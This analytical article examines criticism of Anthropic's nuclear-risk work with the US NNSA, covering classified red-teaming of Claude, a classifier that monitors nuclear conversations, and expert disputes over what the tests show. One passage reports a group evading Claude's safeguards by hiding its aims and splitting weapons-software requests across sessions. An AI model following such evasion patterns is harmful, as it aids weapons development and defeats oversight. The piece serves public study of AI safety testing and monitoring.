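# Criticism of Anthropic's Nuclear Safeguards Partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration

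## What Anthropic and NNSA tested and built

Since 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has tested whether Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a jointly developed tool that flags worrying nuclear conversations with Claude. When WIRED reported on the work that October, outside experts told the magazine that they doubted how much the tests prove and asked for a clearer account of the risk.

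NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It oversees the laboratories that design American warheads, so its staff can judge whether an answer to a weapons question is correct. Most Anthropic staff lack the knowledge to do this and are not allowed to acquire it without security clearances.

The law is an obstacle, as is the lack of expertise. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on the design and production of nuclear weapons is called Restricted Data, a category that can apply regardless of who produced the information. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes the best-known example, from 1976, when John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, worked out a bomb design on paper using only public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

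A company that wants to test its own model would have to write hard weapons questions, collect the answers and decide which ones were right. Grading the answers requires secrets that the company has no right to hold, and a correct answer might itself count as Restricted Data. In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic called such an evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone."

### Two activities and some confusing words

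The partnership covers red-teaming and a nuclear classifier. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. NNSA staff questioned Claude to learn what information the model contains and what help it would give someone building a nuclear weapon. The classifier is a separate AI system that reads users' conversations with Claude and labels those on nuclear matters as concerning or benign. Because it labels what users type and what Claude replies, rather than assessing the model as red-teaming does, it could work well even if the model contained no dangerous information.

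NNSA drew up a list of warning signs from its red-teaming and gave it to Anthropic. Because this list links the tests to the classifier, criticism of the tests also applies to the classifier.

Some of the terms are misleading. The classifier sorts text, much as a spam filter sorts email, and is unrelated to classifying documents as secret. Anthropic uses "safeguards" to mean the protections a developer builds around an AI model, but in nuclear law "nuclear safeguards" has long meant the accounting and inspection that verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

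### The red-teaming

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of its partnership with NNSA. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had partnered with the agency "last April." This must mean April 2024, because Anthropic had told reporters in November 2024 that the work had been going on since April. The parties may have signed an agreement in February and begun testing in April, but Anthropic does not give that explanation in either document. The two-month difference does not affect the later dispute.

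Axios published the first public account, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, on November 14, 2024. NNSA had first tested Claude 3 Sonnet. A pilot program running to February 2025 also let the agency red-team the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The testers worked in a Top Secret environment, for which Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic told Axios it believed no frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had run in such an environment before.

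Wendin Smith, then NNSA's associate administrator for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, said the purpose was to test whether AI can generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. The work was also in line with President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

NNSA tested Claude in a "Top Secret environment," a secure cloud that protects the testers' questions and the model's answers. Running a model there does not train it on secrets. Claude's answers could be based only on its existing training and what the testers typed in.

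It is also unclear how much secret material the testers could type in. Top Secret is a level of secrecy, while Restricted Data is a category of subject matter with its own access rules, so testers may not automatically discuss warhead design in a Top Secret cloud. NNSA (2026) announced in June of that year that a cloud environment, again built with Amazon, had become the first to receive enterprise authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data. The announcement does not concern the Claude tests, and a single project might have had its own authorization in 2024.

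The division of labor was unusual for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) explains that the government did the red-teaming directly because nuclear weapons information is so sensitive. Anthropic shared what it had learned about identifying and reducing risk in other CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) fields, and NNSA adapted this to its own domain.

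Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests internally, according to the 2025 system card, and relies on partners to assess those risks. Its threshold for concern is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it. A higher threshold is whether a model can substantially help a moderately resourced state program. For the nuclear part of both, Anthropic depends on NNSA, which shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive information.

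So Anthropic knows only part of how its model performed, and the public knows less. The company withheld the pilot's findings in 2024, although it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. Its policy since then has been not to publish the results. In the March 2025 post, Anthropic judged that its models did not pose substantially elevated risks to national security, but that judgment covered all domains together, and the evidence it presented came from cybersecurity and biology.

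### Building the classifier

On August 21, 2025 Anthropic announced that it had gone from assessing the risk to monitoring for it. The difficulty it set out to solve is that nuclear knowledge is dual-use. The physics behind a power reactor is also the physics behind a bomb, and a student of nuclear engineering will ask Claude many questions that a weapons builder might ask too. In a longer technical post, Anthropic described how it and NNSA, together with DOE's national laboratories, built a system to tell such people apart:

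1. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, drawing on a year of red-teaming. These are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation may concern weapons development, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list controlled but not classified, so that it could lawfully hand it to Anthropic's staff.
2. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that can label nuclear queries in real time.
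3. Anthropic produced synthetic prompts, which are test conversations written for the purpose. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them. Some were concerning and some benign, so each came with an expected label.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels.
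5. Anthropic adjusted the system in light of NNSA's comments and went through the cycle again.

The third step addressed a problem that Anthropic considered harder than the engineering. An ordinary test would have required material that neither side could freely share, because NNSA's knowledge of what a dangerous conversation contains was classified and Anthropic owed its users privacy in their real conversations. Invented conversations let the two compare labels without sharing that material. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson gave reporters the same reason, and it puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

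Accounts differ on what the prompts were for. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used them to both train and test the classifier. In its own post, Anthropic says it used them to validate the classifier, and that NNSA's feedback on the results shaped the next version. The post does not specify what type of model the classifier is or what other material went into it.

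Anthropic reported that in this preliminary testing the classifier flagged 94.8% of concerning conversations (the detection rate) and no benign ones (false positives). Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which is the source of the "96% accuracy" in the headlines. Axios first reported that the classifier had labeled harmless conversations as harmful, then issued a correction saying that it had labeled 5.2% of the harmful ones as benign.

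By the time of the announcement, the classifier was already running on some real conversations. These were more varied than the synthetic ones, and here false positives did appear. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, reviews flagged conversations together, and the extra context allowed it to identify these as harmless discussion of current events. Anthropic treats the episode as a case for combining tools, which seems fair, though it also means that the classifier's label is only preliminary.

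The post gives one example of the classifier correctly detecting concerning prompts in use. Anthropic's own red-teamers, who are separate from NNSA's, routinely test the company's systems with deliberately concerning prompts. The nuclear classifier flagged queries from some of them who did not know it was live. This was a kind of blind test, since nobody had written the prompts with this classifier in mind. But the red-teamers were employees posing as malicious users, and Anthropic gave no example of the classifier catching a real user seeking weapons help.

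Anthropic also promised to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies building the most advanced models, so that other developers could set up something similar with NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

### A monitor, not a block

Much of the public understanding of the classifier is based on a misreading. On the day of the announcement, Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said the classifier "can block" concerning conversations and gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example, although the classifier is supposed to leave those alone. Five days later, *Morning Briefing* (2025) in Exchange Monitor, a trade publication that covers the nuclear weapons complex, also said that Anthropic blocks concerning conversations.

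Anthropic described the classifier as "an experimental addition" to its safeguards that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic." It did not give the percentage; Axios called it a limited amount. The technical post does not describe the classifier blocking answers, but its wording is partly responsible for the confusion on this point. It says the classifier works in real time, and it introduces the test results by warning that an overcautious AI system might refuse legitimate coursework while a permissive one might assist bad actors. A reader could easily conclude that the classifier itself refuses requests.

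The same classifier could be used for blocking or monitoring, depending on what other software does with its label. A blocking system cuts off the reply when the label is concerning, while a monitor records the label so that a person or another program can review the conversation. With a monitor, a user may already have the answer by the time anybody reviews the exchange, and conversations outside the monitored share of traffic never reach the classifier. The protection at that point is Claude's own training to refuse harmful requests, which is separate from the classifier and does not depend on NNSA's list.

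Anthropic may have changed this since August 2025, but nothing in its later publications suggests it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, repeats the account of the partnership almost word for word, including the February 2024 start date, and still refers only to "targeted safety measures." Anthropic and the government also split in 2026 over military uses of Claude.

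The blocking that Anthropic does describe is for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, lists real-time classifier guards among the protections against those weapons, and does not include nuclear weapons in the four categories of catastrophic risk that it assesses. In October, on a web page summarizing each model's safety testing, Anthropic (2026) described automated filters "designed to detect and block" attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The entries there for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, released that autumn, mention no such filters for nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic has no nuclear block, because a company might have reasons not to disclose one. But in Anthropic's published descriptions, the nuclear classifier is a monitoring tool, and the company has not announced that it moved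 beyond the experimental stage.

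## Khlaaf's objections and the replies from Anthropic, NNSA and other experts

Matthew Gault (2025), a journalist who covers technology and nuclear war, reported the views of the partnership's supporters and critics in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, published in WIRED on October 20. He had statements from Anthropic and NNSA and spoke to two outside experts. Oliver Stephenson works on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that atomic scientists founded in 1945. He thought the work was reasonable but poorly explained. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had much stronger objections.

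Khlaaf's field is safety engineering, the work of showing that a complex system will not cause unacceptable harm. According to her AI Now Institute biography, she has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants, and she led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. The biography lists no work on weapons design. NNSA's staff know more about that subject than she does but are less free to discuss it.

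Two of Khlaaf's papers explain more fully the arguments that WIRED quoted briefly. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have adopted safety engineering terms and changed their meaning. In *Fission for Algorithms*, published a few weeks after the WIRED article, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) criticized the use of AI in licensing nuclear reactors and warned about AI companies' access to nuclear data.

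Gault's article calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater" (security theater makes people feel safer without making them much safer). The AI Now Institute reprints the passage on its website with both phrases outside quotation marks, as Gault's summary of Khlaaf's view rather than her own words. She presumably accepts the summary, since the institute is her employer and chose to reprint it. The "promise" is also a paraphrase. In August Anthropic announced a tool that monitors some conversations, but it did not promise that Claude would never help.

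### What Khlaaf argues

Most of her case rests on one premise, that a language model is only as good as its training data. Her criticism of the red-teaming applies this to Claude:

1. A model that never saw sensitive nuclear material in training probably cannot show much nuclear capability.
2. If Claude is such a model, NNSA's testers would have got little out of it, whether their questions were good or bad.
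3. A reassuring result would therefore not show that the questions were comprehensive.

If Claude's training data contained no sensitive nuclear information, a failure to find any would not show whether NNSA's tests work. Khlaaf's argument is conditional because she does not know what the training data contained or what NNSA found.

Khlaaf and Myers West had already raised a broader complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization detects it and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West object that developers do this without specifying the setting in which harm would occur, so the results cannot show that a system meets a safety requirement. On this view, NNSA's tests would prove little even if Claude did hold secrets. The classifier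 was also tested by accident when it flagged Anthropic employees who did not know it was running, and that test fit the cybersecurity definition better.

Khlaaf argues that if the red-teaming was inconclusive, NNSA's risk indicators are based on an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge. She concludes that a classifier built from those indicators falls far short of nuclear safeguarding in the legal and technical sense.

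She also thinks the science does not support the effort's assumption that nuclear capabilities will emerge in Anthropic's models without further training. An emergent capability is one that appears in a model although nobody trained for it specifically. Her later statements apply the same standard to other claims about AI danger. In September 2026, she said that "scientific claims require falsifiability," in a remark reproduced from CNN on the AI Now Institute's *Related Press* page. If Anthropic believes that a future Claude could help build a bomb, she would want to know what evidence would prove that belief wrong.

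Her objection about data concerns what such partnerships might lead to. AI companies are lightly regulated and want more training data, and the government holds data that nobody else has. She asked WIRED whether such companies should have access to extremely sensitive national security information. The worry follows from her premise about training data. If secrets are what would make a model dangerous, giving them to AI companies could create the risk that the classifier is supposed to catch.

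Finally, she doubts that language models are reliable enough for exact sciences, since they can fail at basic mathematics. Guerra and Khlaaf cite evidence from 2024 and 2025. In an OpenAI study of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50%. In a medical study, small changes in wording cut models' accuracy by up to 38%. Models have improved a great deal since then. Their unreliability could also suggest either that a chatbot would be little use to a bomb-maker or that governments should keep chatbots away from nuclear work.

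A critic can consistently call the models too error-prone for nuclear science and also fear what they would do with nuclear data, because a model that cannot do the calculations for a weapon could still repeat a passage from a secret document.

### What the replies answer

Anthropic disagreed with Khlaaf. A spokesperson told WIRED that much of the company's safety work is meant to identify and reduce risks before they arise, and that the classifier is an example.

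There is a good case for starting this work before a dangerous model exists. The secure tests, the shareable list and the synthetic prompts took Anthropic and NNSA more than a year. A company that waited for a dangerous model would have to release it without protection or delay it until the work was done. If no dangerous model ever comes, the company will have lost some engineering time and reviewed some harmless conversations.

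This reply addresses the charge that the classifier is moot because Claude holds no secrets today, but it does not show that a future Claude will be dangerous, which is what Khlaaf disputes. Anthropic's argument does not depend on her phrase "without further training" being true, because the company continually trains new models. Whether those models could become dangerous without secret data is a separate question from whether it is wise to prepare.

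Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, explained to WIRED why the list of indicators matters. Because it is unclassified, Anthropic's technical staff can work with it and other companies can adopt it. This is a partial answer to two of the objections. It shows that the classifier did not require NNSA to give Anthropic classified information. It also makes "common nuclear knowledge" look like an unfair description. Someone who knows how warheads work can pick out which public details matter without revealing why, and that selection is expertise even if every item on the list is public. (The selection may itself be a hint to a weapons builder, which would explain why NNSA controls the list.)

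Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told WIRED in a statement that the agency's expertise puts it in a unique position to help with this work, much as she had told Axios a year earlier. The Department of Energy's *Wendin Smith* page lists her as a Deputy Under Secretary and an associate administrator. Her office runs programs against nuclear terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons.

That is true, and it explains why Anthropic went to NNSA. But it addresses who should do the testing, not Khlaaf's complaint about what the testing can show. If the model lacks the relevant nuclear knowledge, even expert testers learn little about how good their questions are.

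NNSA had its own reasons for testing, however. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, President Biden's October 2024 memorandum made NNSA the government's lead for testing the most advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, explicitly including red-teaming. The agency therefore needed to know whether Claude could help someone build a weapon. A finding that it could offer little help would have been useful, though less so if the test questions were poor. This makes it harder to dismiss the tests as publicity for Anthropic.

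None of these replies deals with whether NNSA's questions were comprehensive, or with the unreliability of language models in exact sciences.

### Two meanings of "safeguards"

Khlaaf's comparison with nuclear safeguarding is the easiest of her objections to settle, because Anthropic does not use "safeguards" in the sense it has in nuclear law. There, as Guerra and Khlaaf explain, safeguards are obligations that states take on mainly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states comply.

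| | Nuclear safeguards | Anthropic's nuclear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Detect early if a country misuses nuclear material or technology | Detect conversations that may concern weapons development |
| Basis | International treaty and national law | Anthropic's own decision |
| Object of the checks | Nuclear material, facilities and records | What users type and what Claude replies |
| Who does the checking | The IAEA and national authorities | Anthropic, with NNSA reviewing results on synthetic prompts |

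Khlaaf is right that the classifier is not a nuclear safeguard in the legal sense. Anthropic invited the comparison by using the phrase "nuclear safeguards for AI" in the title of its August post. The post itself describes a tool for spotting misuse of a chatbot and does not claim that the tool verifies any country's compliance with a treaty. Readers who know the older legal meaning could still expect something much stronger from the title.

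Khlaaf's phrase also covers the technical sense, where the comparison is more informative. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale that engineers use for safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown. At the lowest of its four levels, the function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. At the highest, the limit is 0.01%.

The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning conversations in its test. If that were its true failure rate, the classifier would belong in the lowest band and would cut the number of unnoticed concerning conversations by a factor of about 19. This estimate favors the classifier, because the test prompts were synthetic and the classifier scanned only part of Claude's traffic.

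An imperfect monitor can still be worth having, especially when Claude is also trained to refuse harmful requests. But a safety engineer would ask how much risk is acceptable and then show that all the layers of protection together keep the risk within that limit, and Anthropic does neither in its post.

Poor tests would not necessarily have produced a poor list, contrary to the other half of the objection. NNSA's staff already knew from their work what a weapons program needs to find out, so they could have written a useful list of worrying questions even if Claude had answered every one wrongly. The red-teaming may have taught them how such conversations unfold, but their knowledge of weapons did not come from Claude. The list could still be poor for other reasons, which outsiders cannot judge without seeing it.

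### Who gets the data

The public record indicates that NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, the unclassified list, and some example prompts, and that NNSA's tests did not train Claude on secrets. The objection about data is therefore weak as a criticism of the red-teaming and the classifier.

The Atomic Energy Act also strictly regulates nuclear weapons data, although the law has few provisions that address chatbots. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that lawmakers and nuclear regulators have not worked out how existing controls apply to AI models. If a company trained a model on sensitive data, the model would contain some representation of that data, and attackers can sometimes recover training data by studying a model's outputs, even when the original documents are locked away.

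Guerra and Khlaaf take their examples mostly from other companies. Microsoft told regulators that AI for reactor licensing needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as historical records, and OpenAI has a partnership with the national laboratories on nuclear weapons security. They argue that both arrangements would give the companies sensitive nuclear information, either through training or what staff type in.

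Comparable arrangements at Anthropic make the objection more serious. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise use* (2025) describes making Claude available to about 10,000 staff at Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear warheads. It was published in July, six weeks before the classifier announcement, and names nuclear deterrence among the research areas that would benefit. Researchers could load hundreds of documents or more than 100,000 lines of code at once, and analyze nuclear simulations. The announcement lists protections such as encryption, audit logs and access limits. It also mentions sharing insights among teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects," but does not explain how Claude would handle the boundary.

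Anthropic later announced a broader, multi-year partnership with DOE under the Genesis Mission, the program President Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI in science. Anthropic said the partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. Its engineers would build tools for DOE researchers, and Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research. Anthropic also said it would use lessons from this work to develop its tools, although the passage concerns how people and AI work together and does not mention training on laboratory data. The announcement cites the nuclear classifier as a past project with DOE. Anthropic therefore used its safety work as a credential when it sought broader access, which is close to the pattern Khlaaf described.

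Khlaaf blames the government as much as the companies. In a comment to 404 Media, quoted on the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms* page, she said a DOE presentation on AI in nuclear power confirmed "the DOE's strategy to use generative AI for nuclear purposes and licensing," as opposed to a few private initiatives. NNSA (2025) also showed interest in AI a week after the Genesis order, when it asked for information on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security."

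Analysts who don't oppose the AI industry also see a security problem in such partnerships. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, accepts that collaboration can strengthen defense research. But it warns that entangling AI companies with the laboratories behind the nuclear deterrent has important implications for national security.

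The most important distinction is between using a model on sensitive data and training a model on it. None of these announcements shows Anthropic training a model on nuclear secrets, but they also do not set out the terms that would rule it out. Those terms are worth knowing because Anthropic has provided "custom models for national security customers," as its head, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). A custom model might involve training on a customer's data or might only have different rules about what it refuses.

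The day after Amodei's statement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which put the arrangements in doubt for reasons unrelated to nuclear secrecy. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that he acted after Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore among the places where Claude was in use. An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor (*Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*) that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." That review would include the laboratory work, where the concern about data is strongest.

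### Stephenson's middle position

Stephenson agreed in part with both sides. He told WIRED that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously, but that the models of the time did not worry him greatly in most cases. He thought it prudent to prepare because nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years. This is close to Anthropic's defense, but he wanted the company to describe its risk model in more detail.

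A risk model describes how the harm would come about. Here, it would cover who the user is, what they cannot already do, what Claude would supply, and how much closer to a weapon that would bring them. Anthropic's risk thresholds specify the user. On the other three points, its August post says only that models might provide "dangerous technical knowledge."

Anthropic has a reason to be careful about saying more. The *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which Anthropic promised to share its approach, warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats can create "information and attention hazards," meaning they might teach something dangerous or draw the wrong people's attention to it. That is a good reason to leave out technical details, but a weaker one for not saying, in general terms, which kind of help Anthropic fears.

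How much weight Khlaaf's argument deserves depends on which risk is at issue. She is largely right if the fear is that Claude will leak secrets, because a model cannot leak information it never had. But keeping secrets out of its training data offers much less protection against Claude helping someone find, combine and understand information that is already public.

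## Whether a model without nuclear secrets can pose a nuclear risk

The case for concern about Claude combines three claims, which call for different evidence:

- Claude holds nuclear secrets that it could reveal.
- Claude can assemble sensitive knowledge from open sources.
- Knowledge of this kind would help someone build a weapon.

Khlaaf's argument mainly addresses the claim about secrets, while Stephenson's worry about future models is closer to the claim about open sources. Either claim matters in practice only if a would-be builder lacks the knowledge and can use it.

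### What Anthropic trains Claude on

Anthropic discloses what kinds of training data it uses but little about their content. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic trained those models on public internet pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and labeling services, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data it generated itself. Its web crawler does not access pages that require a password or a sign-in. The descriptions of newer models are similar. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, "public and private datasets," and synthetic data from other models.

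Deliberate training on classified material is unlikely because classified documents are kept on closed networks that a public crawler cannot reach, and anyone who passed them to staff without clearances would be breaking the law.

Claude could still hold secrets. If someone leaks a secret onto an open web page, a crawler can collect it. Anthropic does not disclose its licensed sources, the size of its dataset or the mix of subjects in it, which it says are proprietary. It says it cleans the data by "deduplication and classification," but does not say what the classification removes. Khlaaf's premise is plausible, but neither she nor anyone else outside the company can confirm it.

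Even if its training data contained no nuclear secrets, a model might still be able to infer some. A reader can sometimes work out something from several harmless documents that none of them contains.

### Weapon designs from public sources

People have done this with nuclear weapons, and some of the best evidence comes from the US government. In May 1964 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, to learn how easily another country could design a bomb. It paid three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience. They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. By April 1967, after three person-years of work, they had a design that Livermore's weapons experts apparently judged credible. (The "apparently" is necessary because the government redacted much of the summary before releasing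 it.)

John Aristotle Phillips's 1976 student paper supports the same conclusion. It is weaker evidence because nobody built or tested his design, but he had less training. According to Princeton CITP, Phillips called himself a below-average physics student and argued that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could."

US law also assumes that people can assemble dangerous knowledge from open sources. Most information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is "born secret," meaning it is classified as soon as it is created. Anyone who communicates it with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can face criminal penalties.

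The government relied on this doctrine in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but said the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." A court temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year, after others had published similar material, and the magazine ran the article.

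Princeton CITP thinks the same reasoning could well apply to a chatbot whose answer combines public facts into a weapon design. If people could extract such information from a model that anyone can download, the model itself might be born secret. With a closed model such as Claude, whose developer can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. On this reading, Claude could produce legally secret information without having been given any.

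None of this shows that Claude can do what the Livermore physicists did. The born-secret doctrine reflects what officials feared, and the precedents involve people, three of whom had doctorates in physics. Whether a model could replace such people depends partly on how good it is at physics.

### Newer evidence from mathematics and physics

Khlaaf's objection that language models can fail at basic mathematics no longer describes the best models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) cites important open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. (An agent is a language model with tools, such as web search and the ability to run code.) In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise, which is relevant because Anthropic's lower threshold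 for concern is about users with only a basic technical background.

Chandra and colleagues tested agents on 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighboring specialty considerably longer. With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

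When the researchers turned off web search, Astra dropped to 46 and Claude stayed at 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature.

These results weaken Khlaaf's premise that a model is only as good as its training data. The premise holds for methods, which the models had presumably learned from published papers, but not for answers. As far as the researchers know, none of the solutions was public, though they could not rule out a leak because some contributors had used AI tools on their problems. The models reached the solutions by adapting known calculations. If a model can do this, a fact's absence from its training data is poor evidence that the model cannot work it out.

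The gains also bear on her objection that the science does not support expecting nuclear capabilities to emerge "without further training." They show that training on general data can produce expert-level calculation across many specialties, with no known use of secret data. But because the gains came with newly trained models, they do not show an existing model acquiring a skill by itself.

These results are not evidence about weapons. None of the eleven areas that the problems cover is weapons physics. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which means extending a known result with known techniques to get an answer that can be checked. In their experience, agents are bad at switching to a different problem when the original is too hard, and agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A weapons designer would have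 to decide which calculations to do and whether the results hold for real materials, and much of the data needed to judge that is secret.

Models also remain less reliable at recalling facts than at calculating. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. It gave more right answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but slightly more wrong ones too. A novice, who would need Claude most, probably would not catch the errors that an expert might.

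As a historical example of the consequences of an error, Gault wrote that a "math error" tripled the yield of a bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific in 1954. The test was Castle Bravo, and both the math error and the tripling are doubtful. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) puts this at roughly twice what the designers expected. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), the highest prediction was 6 megatons, which would make the actual yield two and a half times that prediction.

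The usual explanation, which the think tank Brookings gives, is that scientists did not realize how much the lithium fuel would contribute. That would be a gap in their knowledge of physics rather than a math error. But Bates and Chadwick, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, say the lithium explanation is false. They simulated the test with modern computer codes and found that the reactions usually blamed added little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the calculations made before the test, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

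So Castle Bravo is a better example of how far calculation can mislead professional designers, even with full access to secret data, than of bad arithmetic. This is another reason not to infer too much from a model's score on physics problems.

### Material, equipment and who could use the help

Someone with a credible design still needs fissile material to build a nuclear bomb. In practice, that means plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making it takes reactors or enrichment plants that are expensive and hard to hide. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), past efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded because fissile material is hard to acquire and large nuclear facilities are easy to see.

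The design precedents support this. The Livermore physicists finished their design in 1967, and far more information is public now, yet no private group is known to have built a nuclear bomb. Phillips wanted to show the government that it needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Princeton CITP similarly suggests that for AI, governments might do better to intervene at later steps than to restrict information.

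The material is less of an obstacle for a state. A government with a civilian nuclear program may already have it, or be able to make it, but lack experienced designers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* argues that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state would need to design a bomb and conceal the work. In its worst case, leading models rival whole design teams within a few years. This forecast is based on simulations of how quickly technologies that aid or detect proliferation might improve, not on tests of what any model can do. The paper also concedes that models' expertise is often narrow and can be less reliable than a human researcher's.

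For nuclear weapons, one of Anthropic's two thresholds therefore seems harder to reach than the other. A science graduate with Claude's help but no plutonium is not close to a bomb. Claude could more plausibly give substantial help to a moderately resourced state program, although a state has its own scientists and needs a chatbot less. The difficulty of obtaining material does not apply in the same way to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and also concerned NNSA.

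Anthropic's latest report on real misuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nuclear weapons are not among the report's seven areas of harm, and none of the cases it describes under biological misuse and conventional weapons is nuclear.

The nearest case involves missiles. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for several weapons, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through because the group hid its aims and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. In this and three other weapons development cases, the users already had expertise and hardware, and Claude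 helped them with software. If nuclear misuse followed the same pattern, the concern would be people who already had material and facilities but were short of staff.

In another case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses through intermediaries in other countries. A nuclear program would also need to buy equipment. Helping with purchases requires no knowledge of weapons physics, so Khlaaf's argument about training data doesn't cover it, and a classifier for nuclear topics could easily miss it.

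The lack of a nuclear case is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, and a nuclear case would surely have qualified. But the company can report only what it detects, and it might keep a nuclear case confidential. It also mentions new classifiers that detect and block traffic related to "high-yield explosives and weapons development," but does not say whether they cover nuclear weapons.

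### What a test that finds nothing can show

Khlaaf's criticism of the red-teaming is partly about probability, and an invented example shows how strong that part is. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous nuclear capability, and that NNSA's questions reveal it in 90% of those models and never raise a false alarm. The tests then miss 10 of the dangerous models and pass all 900 harmless ones. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%.

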